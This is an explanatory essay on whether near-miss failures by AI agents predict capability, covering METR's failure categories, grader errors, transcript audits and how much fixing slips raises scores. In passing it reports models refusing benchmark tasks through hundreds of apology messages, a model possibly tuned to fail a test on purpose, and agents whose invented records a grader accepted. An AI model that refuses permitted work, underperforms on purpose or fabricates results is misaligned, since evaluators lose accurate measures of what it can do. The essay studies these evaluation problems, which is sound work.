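# Near-miss failures in AI agent tasks and whether they predict imminent capability

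## What is a near-miss, and what could it predict?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result, until it stops or someone stops it. Researchers test agents by giving them tasks with checkable outcomes, such as repairing a program or extracting a figure from a set of files, and counting how many they complete. A near-miss is a failed run that appears close to success. For example, the agent may have found the right answer but written it in the wrong format, or finished most of a long task and got stuck near the end.

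People tend to treat near-misses as forecasts of success. This reasoning is sometimes right, but it combines several claims that need different evidence. If an agent failed only because of a formatting error, for example, people may expect success after a small repair, or from the next model. When the task is dangerous, such as part of a cyberattack, the same reasoning becomes an argument for adding safeguards now.

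### One failed run

In an invented example, a folder holds a year of readings from five river gauges, one file per gauge. The task is to find the average flow in March across the five, in cubic metres per second to two decimal places, leaving out any faulty readings. The last instruction is to submit only the number.

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open the folder itself. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. It first sends the model a message about its role and tools, followed by the task. The model replies with a line of commentary and a tool call, in this case a request to list the files. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next message. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has run agents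 this way, with a scaffold that also automatically sends the model a message telling it to continue if it writes one without a tool call.

In the invented run, the agent opens the files and works out March averages for the first four gauges: 38.20, 44.10, 40.05 and 45.50. The fifth gauge reported exactly the same value for ten days, so the agent concludes that the sensor had frozen, drops those days and gets 39.00. The mean of the five averages is 41.37, which is correct. The agent submits "41.37 m³/s". The grader, a short program, compares this with the stored answer "41.37" and records a zero because the strings differ.

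A table of results would show only the zero. To learn more, an evaluator has to read the transcript, or log, which is the full record of the model's reasoning, its actions, the tool outputs and the final answer. The transcript would also show how much of the token budget the agent had used. The token budget is the amount of text, counted in words and fragments of words, that a model may read and write before the evaluator stops the run. If the agent had used a sixth of it, the agent submitted without rereading the instructions even though it had ample budget left to do so.

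Graders vary in strictness. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists exact matching, looser matching, tests that execute the agent's code, and language models acting as judges. Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, which matters when grading thousands of runs. It also produces zeros like the one above. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that penalised the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

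An evaluator who wanted a better result from the river agent could add a reminder to the prompt, give the agent a tool that checks the format before submission, train the model further on examples (fine-tuning), or allow it more computation. These are all forms of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that feasible further elicitation would reach. Because the gap is usually unknown, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration. The river agent's score of zero is therefore a result for the model with the scaffold, budget and grader used in that test.

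### Two ways to come close

The river run ended in a slip, which is a failure with an easy fix that should work across tasks. A standing reminder to follow the requested format would probably help here and do little harm on other tasks. METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, calls such failures spurious and distinguishes them from real limitations, which have no obvious fix and which the model may not easily learn to overcome.

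Suppose that in a second run of the same task, the agent reads all five files but does not notice the frozen sensor. It computes 42.00 for the fifth gauge instead of 39.00 and submits 41.97 in the correct format. This is also a near-miss, because the agent got the other four averages right and its answer is less than two per cent off.

Evaluators often want to give such a run partial credit, which is a score for the steps or milestones an agent completed in a run that did not finish the task. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several components, arguing that a customer support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. This seems right for a team improving a product, but partial credit is a much less reliable measure of how far the agent is from success, because steps are not equally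 hard. The second river run scores 80 per cent if each gauge counts equally, but the agent got that score for reading files and taking averages, which is routine. It scored nothing on the frozen sensor, the only part of the task that needed judgement.

The same doubt applies to a published use of the term. In *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, an AI judge classifies some failed attempts as "near-misses". The paper's example is a sequence of labels that was right at every position except one. The paper treats the error as an isolated slip, and it may be one, but the wrong position was a borderline case, where one would expect a gap in understanding to appear first.

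An unfinished run does not always point to a real limitation. An agent might complete four gauges and then run out of budget, or announce that someone else can do the fifth. METR treats giving up with plenty of budget left as a slip. The number of completed steps therefore gives an evaluator a reason to investigate why the run stopped, but does not establish the cause.

### Three claims about the same run

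Someone who reads the first transcript and remarks that the agent "basically solved it" could mean any of the following:

- The scoring claim: the model can already do the task, and the score is wrong.
- The elicitation claim: a modest change of scaffold, prompt, fine-tuning or budget would produce success.
- The forecast claim: a coming model will succeed soon.

The scoring claim is about the present, and an evaluator can start testing it with the transcript. They can check the submitted answer by hand or rerun the grader with a more lenient rule. Whether the score is wrong depends on what the task was meant to measure. The zero is a mistake if the task was meant to measure data analysis, but it is fair if the answer feeds into another program that accepts only a bare number, because the extra unit breaks that program.

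In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from the definition that a model can do a task if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions. Those conditions include prompts and scaffolds, so changing them changes how an ability is elicited, not the ability itself. Because a model might produce right answers by luck or from memory, they also require that the output be best explained by its being directed at the task. Their behavioural test for this is to alter the input. The agent's answer should change accordingly if the evaluator changes the readings in the river files, but stay the same if the evaluator only rewords the question. One transcript with the right number in it therefore supports the scoring claim but doesn't establish it, and the evaluator also needs repeated runs on varied files.

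The elicitation claim is about what would happen under different conditions, so the direct way to support it is to create those conditions and run the agent again. Reading transcripts helps an evaluator choose which change to try, but it is weaker evidence than a rerun because a transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done after the point of failure. In the first river run, no steps remained after the formatting error, so fixing it would very likely turn the zero into a success. If a broken tool call had ended the run at the second file, the transcript would contain no evidence of whether the agent would have spotted the frozen sensor. The UK AI Security Institute makes a similar point about aggregate scores, that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would solve more tasks, or how much each additional unit of effort would help.

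Much also depends on what counts as a "modest" change. A prompt that warns the agent to look for frozen sensors would make the second river run succeed, but mostly by doing the hard part for the agent. One safeguard, which METR recommends, is to develop changes on one set of tasks and measure their effect on another. METR's stated target is capability that is likely to be accessible with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", meaning improvement added after the model's main training. Careful evaluators could still disagree about what is plausible.

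The forecast claim is about models that do not exist yet or that nobody has tested, so studying a single transcript cannot establish it. Testing the claim requires a track record showing whether later models went on to complete the tasks that earlier models nearly completed more often than the tasks on which earlier models made no progress. This comparison is needed because, if new models improve on nearly everything, success will follow near-misses even if near-misses have no special predictive value. The claim must also give a date for "soon". One common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

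One of these claims can be true while another is false. If the scoring claim is true, the grader needs fixing and the model doesn't. The elicitation claim can be false while the forecast claim is true, for example if no prompt gets today's model to notice a frozen sensor but a model with more training does. The elicitation claim can also be true while the forecast claim is false, at least for a while. A new model might be better at every part of the analysis and still write the unit after the number, because nobody changed the habit or the prompt.

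### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes a test by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. The paper argues that language model researchers use the distinction almost entirely to discount successes and seldom to excuse failures. Output format can hide competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but may show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

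Under the definition above, a model has a capability if *some* set of conditions brings it out. One success is therefore enough to prove a capability, provided that luck, memorised answers and cheating do not explain it. A failure does not prove that the capability is absent, because an evaluator cannot feasibly rule out every prompt, tool, budget and round of fine-tuning that anyone might try. How reliable the success has to be depends on the use. A business that wants an agent to handle refunds cares about the typical run, but Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, any situation in which the model succeeds may be a concern.

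This asymmetry matters because developers and regulators base decisions on test results. A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or limits on who may use it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to define and agree on these thresholds while designing the test, rather than debate them during the evaluation. Near-misses are likely to cause this debate. If nobody has decided beforehand whether "41.37 m³/s" counts, people will decide when they already know whether counting it would trigger the safeguards.

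Other people will also try to get the model to work after the evaluator does. Thieves or company employees could modify it, and users of a widely available model may try many approaches that the evaluator never considered. METR gives both as reasons to measure what a model could do with some enhancement as well as what it does as delivered. A third reason is that someone might have adjusted the model specifically to fail the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev with more than 100 contributors, says that the worst behaviour found in testing is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible case, and that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) concludes that decision-makers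 should treat capability scores as lower bounds and keep a safety margin between the measured score and the threshold.

Not every near-miss should count as a success. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that safeguards can restrict beneficial uses or slow development, and so argues for setting thresholds where the risk justifies these drawbacks. If the mere possibility of a hidden capability were enough to trigger safeguards, almost any failed test would trigger them, including one in which the agent never opened a file. Developers need to know how probable success is after a near-miss, and how much effort it would take.

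## How do evaluators tell whether the model, the scaffold or the test failed?

A fault in the model, the scaffold or the test can produce the same score of zero. The river agent that wrote a unit after its number may have ignored the instruction to submit only the number. The scaffold may instead have cut off the end of the prompt, so the model never received the instruction, or the grader may have been stricter than the task required. Only an ignored instruction would be evidence about the model, and even that might reflect a habit that a reminder could change.

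In March 2024 METR published guidelines for sorting failures of this kind. Evaluators have since added audits of the tests and automated searches through transcripts.

### METR's three categories

METR wants evaluators to give the agent a fair chance before they classify its failures. They should at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, let it reason step by step, give it a command line, and provide some way of handling tasks too long for its context window. They then read the runs that still fail and label each failure a slip, a real limitation or a trade-off.

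In this scheme, a slip is a failure unrelated to the model's underlying capability. A little training data, some work on the scaffold or a bug fix removes it, and the same fix works on nearly all other tasks. Some slips are habits of the model, such as refusing on ethical grounds or waiting for a person to approve the next step when nobody is there. Others happen because the model lacks facts that would help on any task, such as the current date or how the tools work, which a few lines in the prompt can supply. Bugs in the agent's code, the task or the computers running it always count as slips, so a grader that marks a right answer wrong is a slip too. The category therefore includes faults of the model, the scaffold and the test.

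METR gives three signs that a slip comes from the model's habits: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject can spot and correct it, a language model (METR had GPT-4 in mind) can learn to recognise examples with high accuracy, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. The last sign matters because a constant bias is easy to correct. If an agent always underestimates how much of the token budget its approach will use, a standing warning might be enough. No single warning will correct estimates that are too low on some tasks and too high on others, and METR counts that as a real limitation.

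Other real limitations on METR's list are reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, losing sight of the goal, and struggling to use information from earlier in the run. "Real" here means that nobody knows of an easy fix. The name is slightly misleading because the cause may not be in the model. For example, the scaffold may lack a tool that would take a lot of work to design.

Whether the frozen river sensor failure counts as a real limitation or a slip depends on what fixes it. METR counts a failure as a real limitation if the agent needed a hint specific to that task, since no single piece of text added to every prompt would supply all such hints. A warning about frozen sensors is a hint of this kind. But if a general reminder to check data for anomalies also made the agent notice the sensor, and did no harm on other tasks, the same failure would be a slip. The evaluator could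 only learn this by trying the reminder.

A trade-off is a failure whose obvious fix would help with the task at hand but may cause trouble on other tasks. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less will let mistakes through elsewhere. Some trade-offs closely resemble slips. Abandoning a whole task with plenty of budget left is a slip, while abandoning one approach too quickly is a trade-off, because an agent that never abandons an approach will waste its budget on hopeless ones.

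### Fixing failures without inflating the score

METR's procedure uses two sets of tasks. On the development set, the evaluator finds the most important causes of failure, tries to fix them and runs the agent again. This continues until no slips remain and the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure, or has dealt with the five biggest and finds that new types keep appearing. The evaluator then runs the agent on the test set to get the score.

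If new slips appear on the test set, the evaluator repairs them too. Real limitations that appear there still count as failures, because the evaluator already made a good-faith effort to address such limitations during development. The evaluator can either repair trade-offs on the test set, as if they were slips, or fix them during development and accept whatever failures remain.

METR allows evaluators to repair a slip on the test set in three ways. They can fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. These options give evidence of quite different strength. Counting the run as a success is reasonable for a slip at the very end, such as the river agent's stray unit, but not for a broken tool call that ended the run early.

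Rerunning also gives the agent a second chance. If an agent succeeds on half of its attempts, rerunning only the failures would lift its score from 50 to 75 per cent even if the repair did nothing. An evaluator can check for this by rerunning the same failures without the repair. Letting the agent continue from the point of failure avoids much of this problem, but requires a saved copy of the agent's working environment.

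The guidelines also include checks on the evaluator. A third party should be able to read the transcripts of failed test runs and confirm that each failure has an explanation and belongs in a permitted category. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the fixes are too specific to the development tasks. A score that falls after the evaluator excludes or repeats some runs suggests that someone is trying to make the model look weak. Evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and METR would ideally have a second team test that declaration by trying to find one.

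When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this method, and had not tested whether the types of failure form natural groups or respond to fixes as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

In a December 2024 online discussion of METR's tests of OpenAI's o1 model, a METR researcher estimated that in experiments with previous models, a small amount of effort had been enough to fix about half of the issues METR classed as spurious. The researcher added that METR's criteria were broad and included many issues that small changes to the scaffold probably would not fix. This is one person's informal estimate, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires spurious failures to be easy to fix. Further training might fix some of the other half, so those issues are not necessarily real limitations.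 Still, an evaluator who counts every spurious failure as a success will overstate how much small fixes can recover.

### Searching thousands of transcripts

METR's procedure depends on someone reading the failed runs, which becomes impractical as their number grows. The UK AI Security Institute had 6,390 transcripts to examine after giving nine models ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity exercises. Many were longer than 10,000 words.

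Its researchers began by reading a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noting anything that suggested a bug or weak elicitation. They then looked for the same features across the whole collection, starting with simple properties such as the number of messages in each transcript and the tools the model had called. These simple checks alone exposed a serious fault, in which one model typed its refusals into the tool for submitting answers and called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. About 30 per cent of the model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95 per cent of its messages in them were variants of an apology for not complying.

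The researchers also searched for key phrases and had a second language model scan messages for statements such as a claim that the task was impossible. Some of the older models eventually stopped working, summarised their progress or asked the user for help, without refusing outright. Their messages grew longer as their tool calls became rarer. The researchers scanned only a sample of transcripts, at about £30 to put one question to 90 of them, and spot-checked the results. The methods sometimes gave different results. The scans flagged very little from one of the newest models, but a phrase search found usage-policy warnings in 31 per cent of its transcripts.

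The original pass rates would not have shown any of this. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute thought the model with the 800-message refusals might have scored much higher without them, but said they could not tell from the data whether any of the models would have solved more tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues give four principles for this sort of work. The evaluator should decide what the analysis is meant to establish, check that the logs contain everything needed for it, write a precise rule for each label and test the rule against human judgement, and only then measure how the labels relate to success. They also propose starting with tasks that almost every agent fails and tasks on which the more capable agents do relatively worse, as they did in their study of τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle an airline's customers. Either pattern suggests that something is wrong with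 the task.

### An error in the transcript may not be the cause

Evaluators who find errors in failed runs also need to measure how often the same errors occur in successful ones. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in 21,730 runs. They then had a language model apply written rules to 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks, flagging tool errors, failures to follow instructions, obstacles in the environment and other features. On two of those three benchmarks, tool errors were very common in failed runs and almost as common in successful ones.

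| Benchmark | What counted as a tool error | Failed runs with an error | Successful runs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (research on the web) | The same navigation step failing at least twice in a row, with no change of approach | 32% | 25% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Any error in calling a tool | 98% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing published results) | Failing to use a provided tool properly | 90% | 84% |

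The low figures for AssistantBench partly reflect a stricter rule, under which an error didn't count if the agent responded by trying something else. The definition of "success" also varied. On SciCode, where agents completed fewer than a tenth of the tasks, it meant passing at least one part of a task.

On CORE-Bench, a tool error barely predicts whether a run fails. If 50 per cent of all runs fail, about 52 per cent of runs with a tool error do. This is probably because agents make such errors all the time and usually recover. An evaluator who read only the failed runs would find a tool error in nine out of ten and could easily conclude that fixing tool use would rescue most of them.

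Even people who know about this mistake can make it. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment, yet they also write that tool errors "account for" upwards of half of failed tasks in many evaluations, citing Kapoor and colleagues among others. The figures in the table show that errors were present in the failed runs, not that they caused the failures.

A large gap in obstacle rates between failed and successful runs is better evidence, but the rule for identifying obstacles can itself create the gap. On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues found an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashed browser, in 56 per cent of failed runs and only 2 per cent of successful ones. But the rule applied only to runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs nearly always fail. The CORE-Bench comparison is more informative because its rule had no such condition.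 There, 40 per cent of failed runs met an obstacle, compared with 11 per cent of successful ones.

An evaluator wants to know whether the run would have succeeded without the error. Kapoor and colleagues say they cannot tell whether fixing the failures they found would lead to success or merely reveal the next error. To find out, they would have to save the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, correct the error and replay the run from there, which was beyond their computing budget.

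It takes less work to ask a reader to find the earliest error that caused the run to fail. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* for agents that operate websites and desktop software. Of 122 genuine failures, they attributed only six to faulty tool arguments or limits on the available actions, and eight to stopping too early. In the largest group, with 36 failures, agents repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times although the screen never changed.

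The contrast with 90 per cent on CORE-Bench comes partly from different tasks and definitions, but much of it probably comes from counting one decisive error per run instead of any error. The repeated clicks also show that a failure can look like a slip and still be hard to classify. A scaffold could easily detect an unchanged screen and interrupt the agent, but evaluators can't tell from the transcript whether the agent would then have found another way to the goal.

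The term "tool error" covers different kinds of failure. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) distinguishes failing to call a needed tool from calling it and then ignoring the result or inventing additional information. Its tasks used tool results that contradicted what a model was likely to remember, so that answers from memory could be detected. The best of 19 models skipped the tool on 12 per cent of the tasks that needed one and ignored the result on 2 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, ignored the result on 30 per cent. A reminder to use the tool might help a model that skips it, but not one that calls it and ignores the result.

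Evaluators can sometimes design a task so that they know what caused a failure. In *HIL-BENCH*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured a few essential pieces of information from programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person about them. With all the information supplied at the start, four leading models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks at least once in three attempts. When the agents had to recognise what was missing and ask for it, they solved 4 to 24 per cent. Since the tasks were otherwise the same, the missing information caused most of the failures.

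That establishes the cause but doesn't make the failure a slip, because an evaluator who supplies the information is doing the part of the task that requires judgement, as with the warning about the frozen sensor. Trinh and colleagues did find that training improved a smaller model's questions and its success rate, including on the kind of task it had not trained on. So the skill can be learned, although a training run is a larger intervention than a line in the prompt.

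### How far to trust the labels

Evaluators often disagree about why a run failed, even when they agree that it did. Dong and colleagues used language models from two companies to judge independently 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. Their verdicts on whether the agent had really failed matched 93 per cent of the time. This gives a kappa of 0.71, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was only 0.41 for the type of failure.

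Two human groups reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models had disagreed, but they did not settle the matter. The two groups' verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.59, while agreement between a human group and a model ranged from 0.19 to 0.32. These figures are pessimistic because the sample was deliberately weighted towards hard cases, but they matter for near-misses, which are often hard cases too. Annotators also differed in how often they blamed the test instead of the agent, from 8 to 20 per cent of the failures in this sample.

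Language models seem better at finding tasks that might be flawed than at deciding which ones are. Kirgis and colleagues checked all 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline by hand and judged 25 to be flawed. GPT-5, reading transcripts of failed runs, flagged 35 tasks. It caught 92 per cent of those the researchers had flagged, but they rejected a third of its flags. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar results. An evaluator who relied on either model alone would blame the test too often and so overestimate the agent.

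The human reference is not perfect either. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them. That is well above the 25 or so expected if each team had flagged about half of the tasks at random, but the teams still disagreed about whether the test was fair on nine tasks.

Labels are more reliable when they describe something visible in the transcript. When Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of flagged runs by hand, they confirmed 87 per cent of the flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench and all of the flags for agents that had verified their work on CORE-Bench. They did not report a similar check for tool errors, or measure how many cases the flagging model had missed. Even for visible behaviour, the result can depend on the method of detection. Soni found that Claude Haiku 4.5 used tools properly on 69 per cent of tasks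 according to fixed rules, and on 76 per cent by majority vote of the rules and two language models. The rules can miss answers that reword the tool's result.

A label such as "the answer included a unit" is safer to rely on than one such as "the agent failed because of the unit".

### When the test is wrong

An evaluator should check that the agent actually failed before asking why. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark for building data pipelines, in which an agent collects data from several sources, loads it into a warehouse and reshapes it into tables. The grader compares each column of a table with a stored answer and fails the table if any column doesn't match. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced 46 correct tables out of 203.

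The auditors looked at 660 columns that did not match the stored answers. For each, Claude Opus 4.5 studied the agent's work and searched for a database query that reproduced the expected values. It found one for 630 of the columns, and comparing that query with the agent's showed where they differed. A data engineer then read all the reports and attributed 442 mismatches to the agent, usually because of faulty logic or wrongly combined tables, and the other 218 (33 per cent) to the benchmark.

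Most of those 218 were right answers in a form the grader rejected. In one column, the agent had to give a country's economic growth rate. It wrote 0.0441 for Aruba, but the stored answer was 4.41, and every value in the column failed for the same reason. In 32 other columns the description was ambiguous, and in 30 the stored answer seemed wrong. One of these 30 was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", but its values only made sense if that meant users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th.

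How much this affected the score depends on what is counted. Of the 81 failed tasks in the audit, 67 contained at least one benchmark error, but 55 of those also contained agent errors, so only 12 failed because of benchmark errors alone. After Zanoli and colleagues corrected the grader and removed the 30 unreliable columns, the agent's score rose from 46 tables to 66, or from 22.7 to 32.5 per cent. That is a large correction, but 137 of the 157 tables that had failed still failed, most of them because another error remained. Kapoor and colleagues feared this would happen when one fixes a visible fault.

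Zanoli and colleagues report that three people who sorted a sample of 50 columns agreed about 95 per cent of the time on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. However, all three worked from reports that Claude had written, so this mainly shows that people classify the same explanation in the same way. Three engineers also wrote their own queries for the 30 doubtful columns without seeing the reports. On average, any two of them agreed on only 58 per cent of these columns, and they matched Claude's proposed correction even less often. The auditors therefore deleted those columns instead of correcting them.

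They left the 32 ambiguous columns in, arguing that an agent should be able to cope with unclear requirements. By contrast, if an agent loses marks for a reasonable interpretation, METR counts that as a bug in the task, and therefore a slip. Kirgis and colleagues excluded eight airline tasks because the instructions were ambiguous. This disagreement is about what the test should measure, so closer reading of the transcripts won't resolve it.

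Errors of this sort also occur outside data pipelines. Dong and colleagues examined 150 recorded failures and found that 23 had been wrongly counted as agent failures, or 15.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10.4 to 22.0. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the grader had rejected its answer or method. The other seven tasks were impossible as set, for example because a website required proof that the visitor was human, or because the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual computer without a battery. The error rate varied from none in 24 on one benchmark to about one in five on two others, though these rates are rough because there were so few runs from each benchmark. The judges' verdicts also depended on the evidence available, as removing the screenshots changed 12 of one model's verdicts and 13 of the other's.

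On τ-Bench Airline the correction was larger still. Kirgis and colleagues scored 13 agents by the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five attempts. Removing the 25 flawed tasks raised the average from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. This implies that agents averaged under 2 per cent on the flawed tasks, as one would expect if the stored answers were wrong or the instructions misleading. The new average covers only the remaining tasks, so it does not show that agents would do equally well on repaired versions of the flawed ones. The same paper mentions a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent on its software tasks, and overly strict grading on CORE-Bench that had a similar effect for another model.

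A faulty test and an overactive scaffold can also hide each other. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this in their own benchmark, which requires an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold did the difficult work of retrying failed requests, removing duplicates and submitting the result. The grader scored the form of the submission and the agent's account of its own work, and gave invented records the same marks as correct ones.

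Replacing only the grader left every model tied, because the scaffold was still doing the models' work for them. If the models had been given that work but the old grader had stayed, it would have misjudged their results. After Zhang and colleagues changed both, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even someone who carefully read the transcript of a failed run on the original benchmark would have learned very little about the model.

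### When passing is not enough

Most of these audits start from failures, so they can only find capability that a test missed. Tests also pass work that nobody could use. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic and human judgement on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code for each task, and METR ran tests that the project's developers had written for that task and that the agent could not see. The code passed 38 per cent of the time (plus or minus 19 percentage points).

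METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found none that the project could accept as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests. Of these four, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, two had other quality problems, and one got the central function wrong in a way the automatic tests missed.

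Four submissions are too few to estimate a rate. If half of all passing submissions were usable, a sample of four would still contain no usable ones about 6 per cent of the time. The two projects also had unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the original developers. A later METR study, which Kirgis and colleagues cite, estimated that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions on SWE-Bench, a popular test of software repair.

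Every submission that METR reviewed had at least three types of flaw, and a project would want all of them fixed before accepting the code. Many of the flaws look like slips, and METR points out that one could simply tell the agent it had forgotten the documentation. METR used a basic scaffold and thought that better prompts or tools might close some of the gap, but did not test this. It estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission usable, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the developers had taken to do the tasks from scratch.

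## If the slips were fixed, how much would the score rise?

Suppose an agent succeeds in 12 per cent of its runs, and an evaluator finds that slips ended another 60 per cent. Fixing the slips would raise the score to 72 per cent only if every one of those runs would otherwise have succeeded, and the evaluator usually cannot establish this from the transcripts.

### What a fix adds to the score

Each run succeeds, ends in a slip, or fails for some other reason. Let S be the share of runs that succeed and s the share that end in a slip. An evaluator now makes a change, such as adding a reminder to the prompt. If the change removes a fraction f of the slips, it frees s × f of all runs to continue. Some of these will fail later for a different reason, so let q be the chance that a freed run goes on to succeed. The change may also break runs that used to succeed, for example by making the agent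 check its work so often that it runs out of budget. If n is the share of all runs that the change newly breaks, then:

new score = S + s·f·q − n

Rerunning the agent with the change in place gives the new score directly. The formula is useful for estimating that score before a rerun, and for judging claims made without one. It assumes that the change doesn't affect runs that failed for other reasons, which is reasonable for a format reminder but less so for a larger token budget.

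In an invented example, every task contains a point where the agent may slip, such as an awkward tool call, and later a real obstacle, such as the frozen river sensor. The agent avoids the slip in 40 per cent of runs and would get past the obstacle in 30 per cent. The two outcomes are independent, so the agent scores 12 per cent (40 per cent of 30 per cent). Slips end 60 per cent of runs and the obstacle ends the other 28 per cent, so slips account for 68 per cent of failures.

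Because of the independence, q is 30 per cent. If the evaluator fixes every slip, breaks nothing and reruns the agent, the score rises from 12 to 30 per cent, far below the 72 per cent it would reach if slips counted as successes. Fixing half the slips, in line with the METR researcher's informal estimate, gives 21 per cent. If the same change also made a quarter of the previously successful runs exhaust their budget, n would be 3 points and the score 18 per cent.

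Evaluators also need to know which slips a published score already excludes. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, reruns an agent after an unreadable or empty answer, a tool failure or a timeout, but never because the answer was wrong. Giving an agent extra credit for the failures that trigger a rerun would count the same repair twice.

### Why q is hard to know

A run that ends early doesn't show what obstacles it would have met later. So in the example, if we know only the share of slips, q could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and the new score anywhere from 12 to 72 per cent.

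Of every 40 runs that reached the obstacle without a slip, 12 got past it. This rate gives a clue to how the other runs would do if their slips were fixed, but they might do better or worse because slips may be more common on some tasks than on others. The table shows three agents that all score 12 per cent and slip in 60 per cent of runs, on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks.

| Where the agent slips | Slip rate on easy / hard tasks | Chance of passing the obstacle on easy / hard tasks | q | Score with every slip fixed |
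|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on all tasks | 60% / 60% | 30% / 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Mostly on hard tasks | 40% / 80% | 40% / 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Mostly on easy tasks | 80% / 40% | 90% / 10% | 63% | 50% |

Slips might be more common on hard tasks because those tasks need more tool calls, or on easy ones if simple calculations require an exact format while harder tasks accept any working program.

Tasks do differ this much. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times and succeeded in 68 per cent of runs overall. It solved 77 of the tasks every time and 28 of them never, so the average is a poor estimate for most individual tasks. An evaluator can do better by estimating q separately for each task, from the runs in which the agent did not slip. This is impossible for tasks where the agent slipped in every run, which are the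 tasks where a fix could make the most difference.

The value of s is uncertain too. In the same study, language models judged where each failed run went wrong, and the three main judges all chose the same step in only 3 of 57 runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and in about 43 per cent of the failed runs they found no single step at which the run went wrong.

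The later errors are occasionally visible. In the data-pipeline audit by Zanoli and colleagues, the grader marked every column, so one error did not hide the next. Correcting the benchmark's errors would have turned only 12 of the 67 failed tasks that contained such errors into passes, which puts q at about 18 per cent.

Otherwise, the evaluator has to correct the suspected slips in some runs and check whether those runs then succeed. *MASIF* (2026) did this for systems of several cooperating agents. The researchers restored each failed run to the point just before a suspected faulty step and continued it in two ways, once with the original step and once with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In four of seven configurations, the correction rescued substantially more runs than replaying the original step did. In one of the others, a mathematics system, replaying the original step rescued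 42.1 per cent of the failed runs, and the correction had no clear additional benefit.

### When every step can fail

Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong. If a task has ten independent steps and the agent cannot recover from an error, its chance of success is its reliability on one step raised to the tenth power. That gives about 35 per cent at 90 per cent reliability, 60 per cent at 95 per cent, and 90 per cent at 99 per cent.

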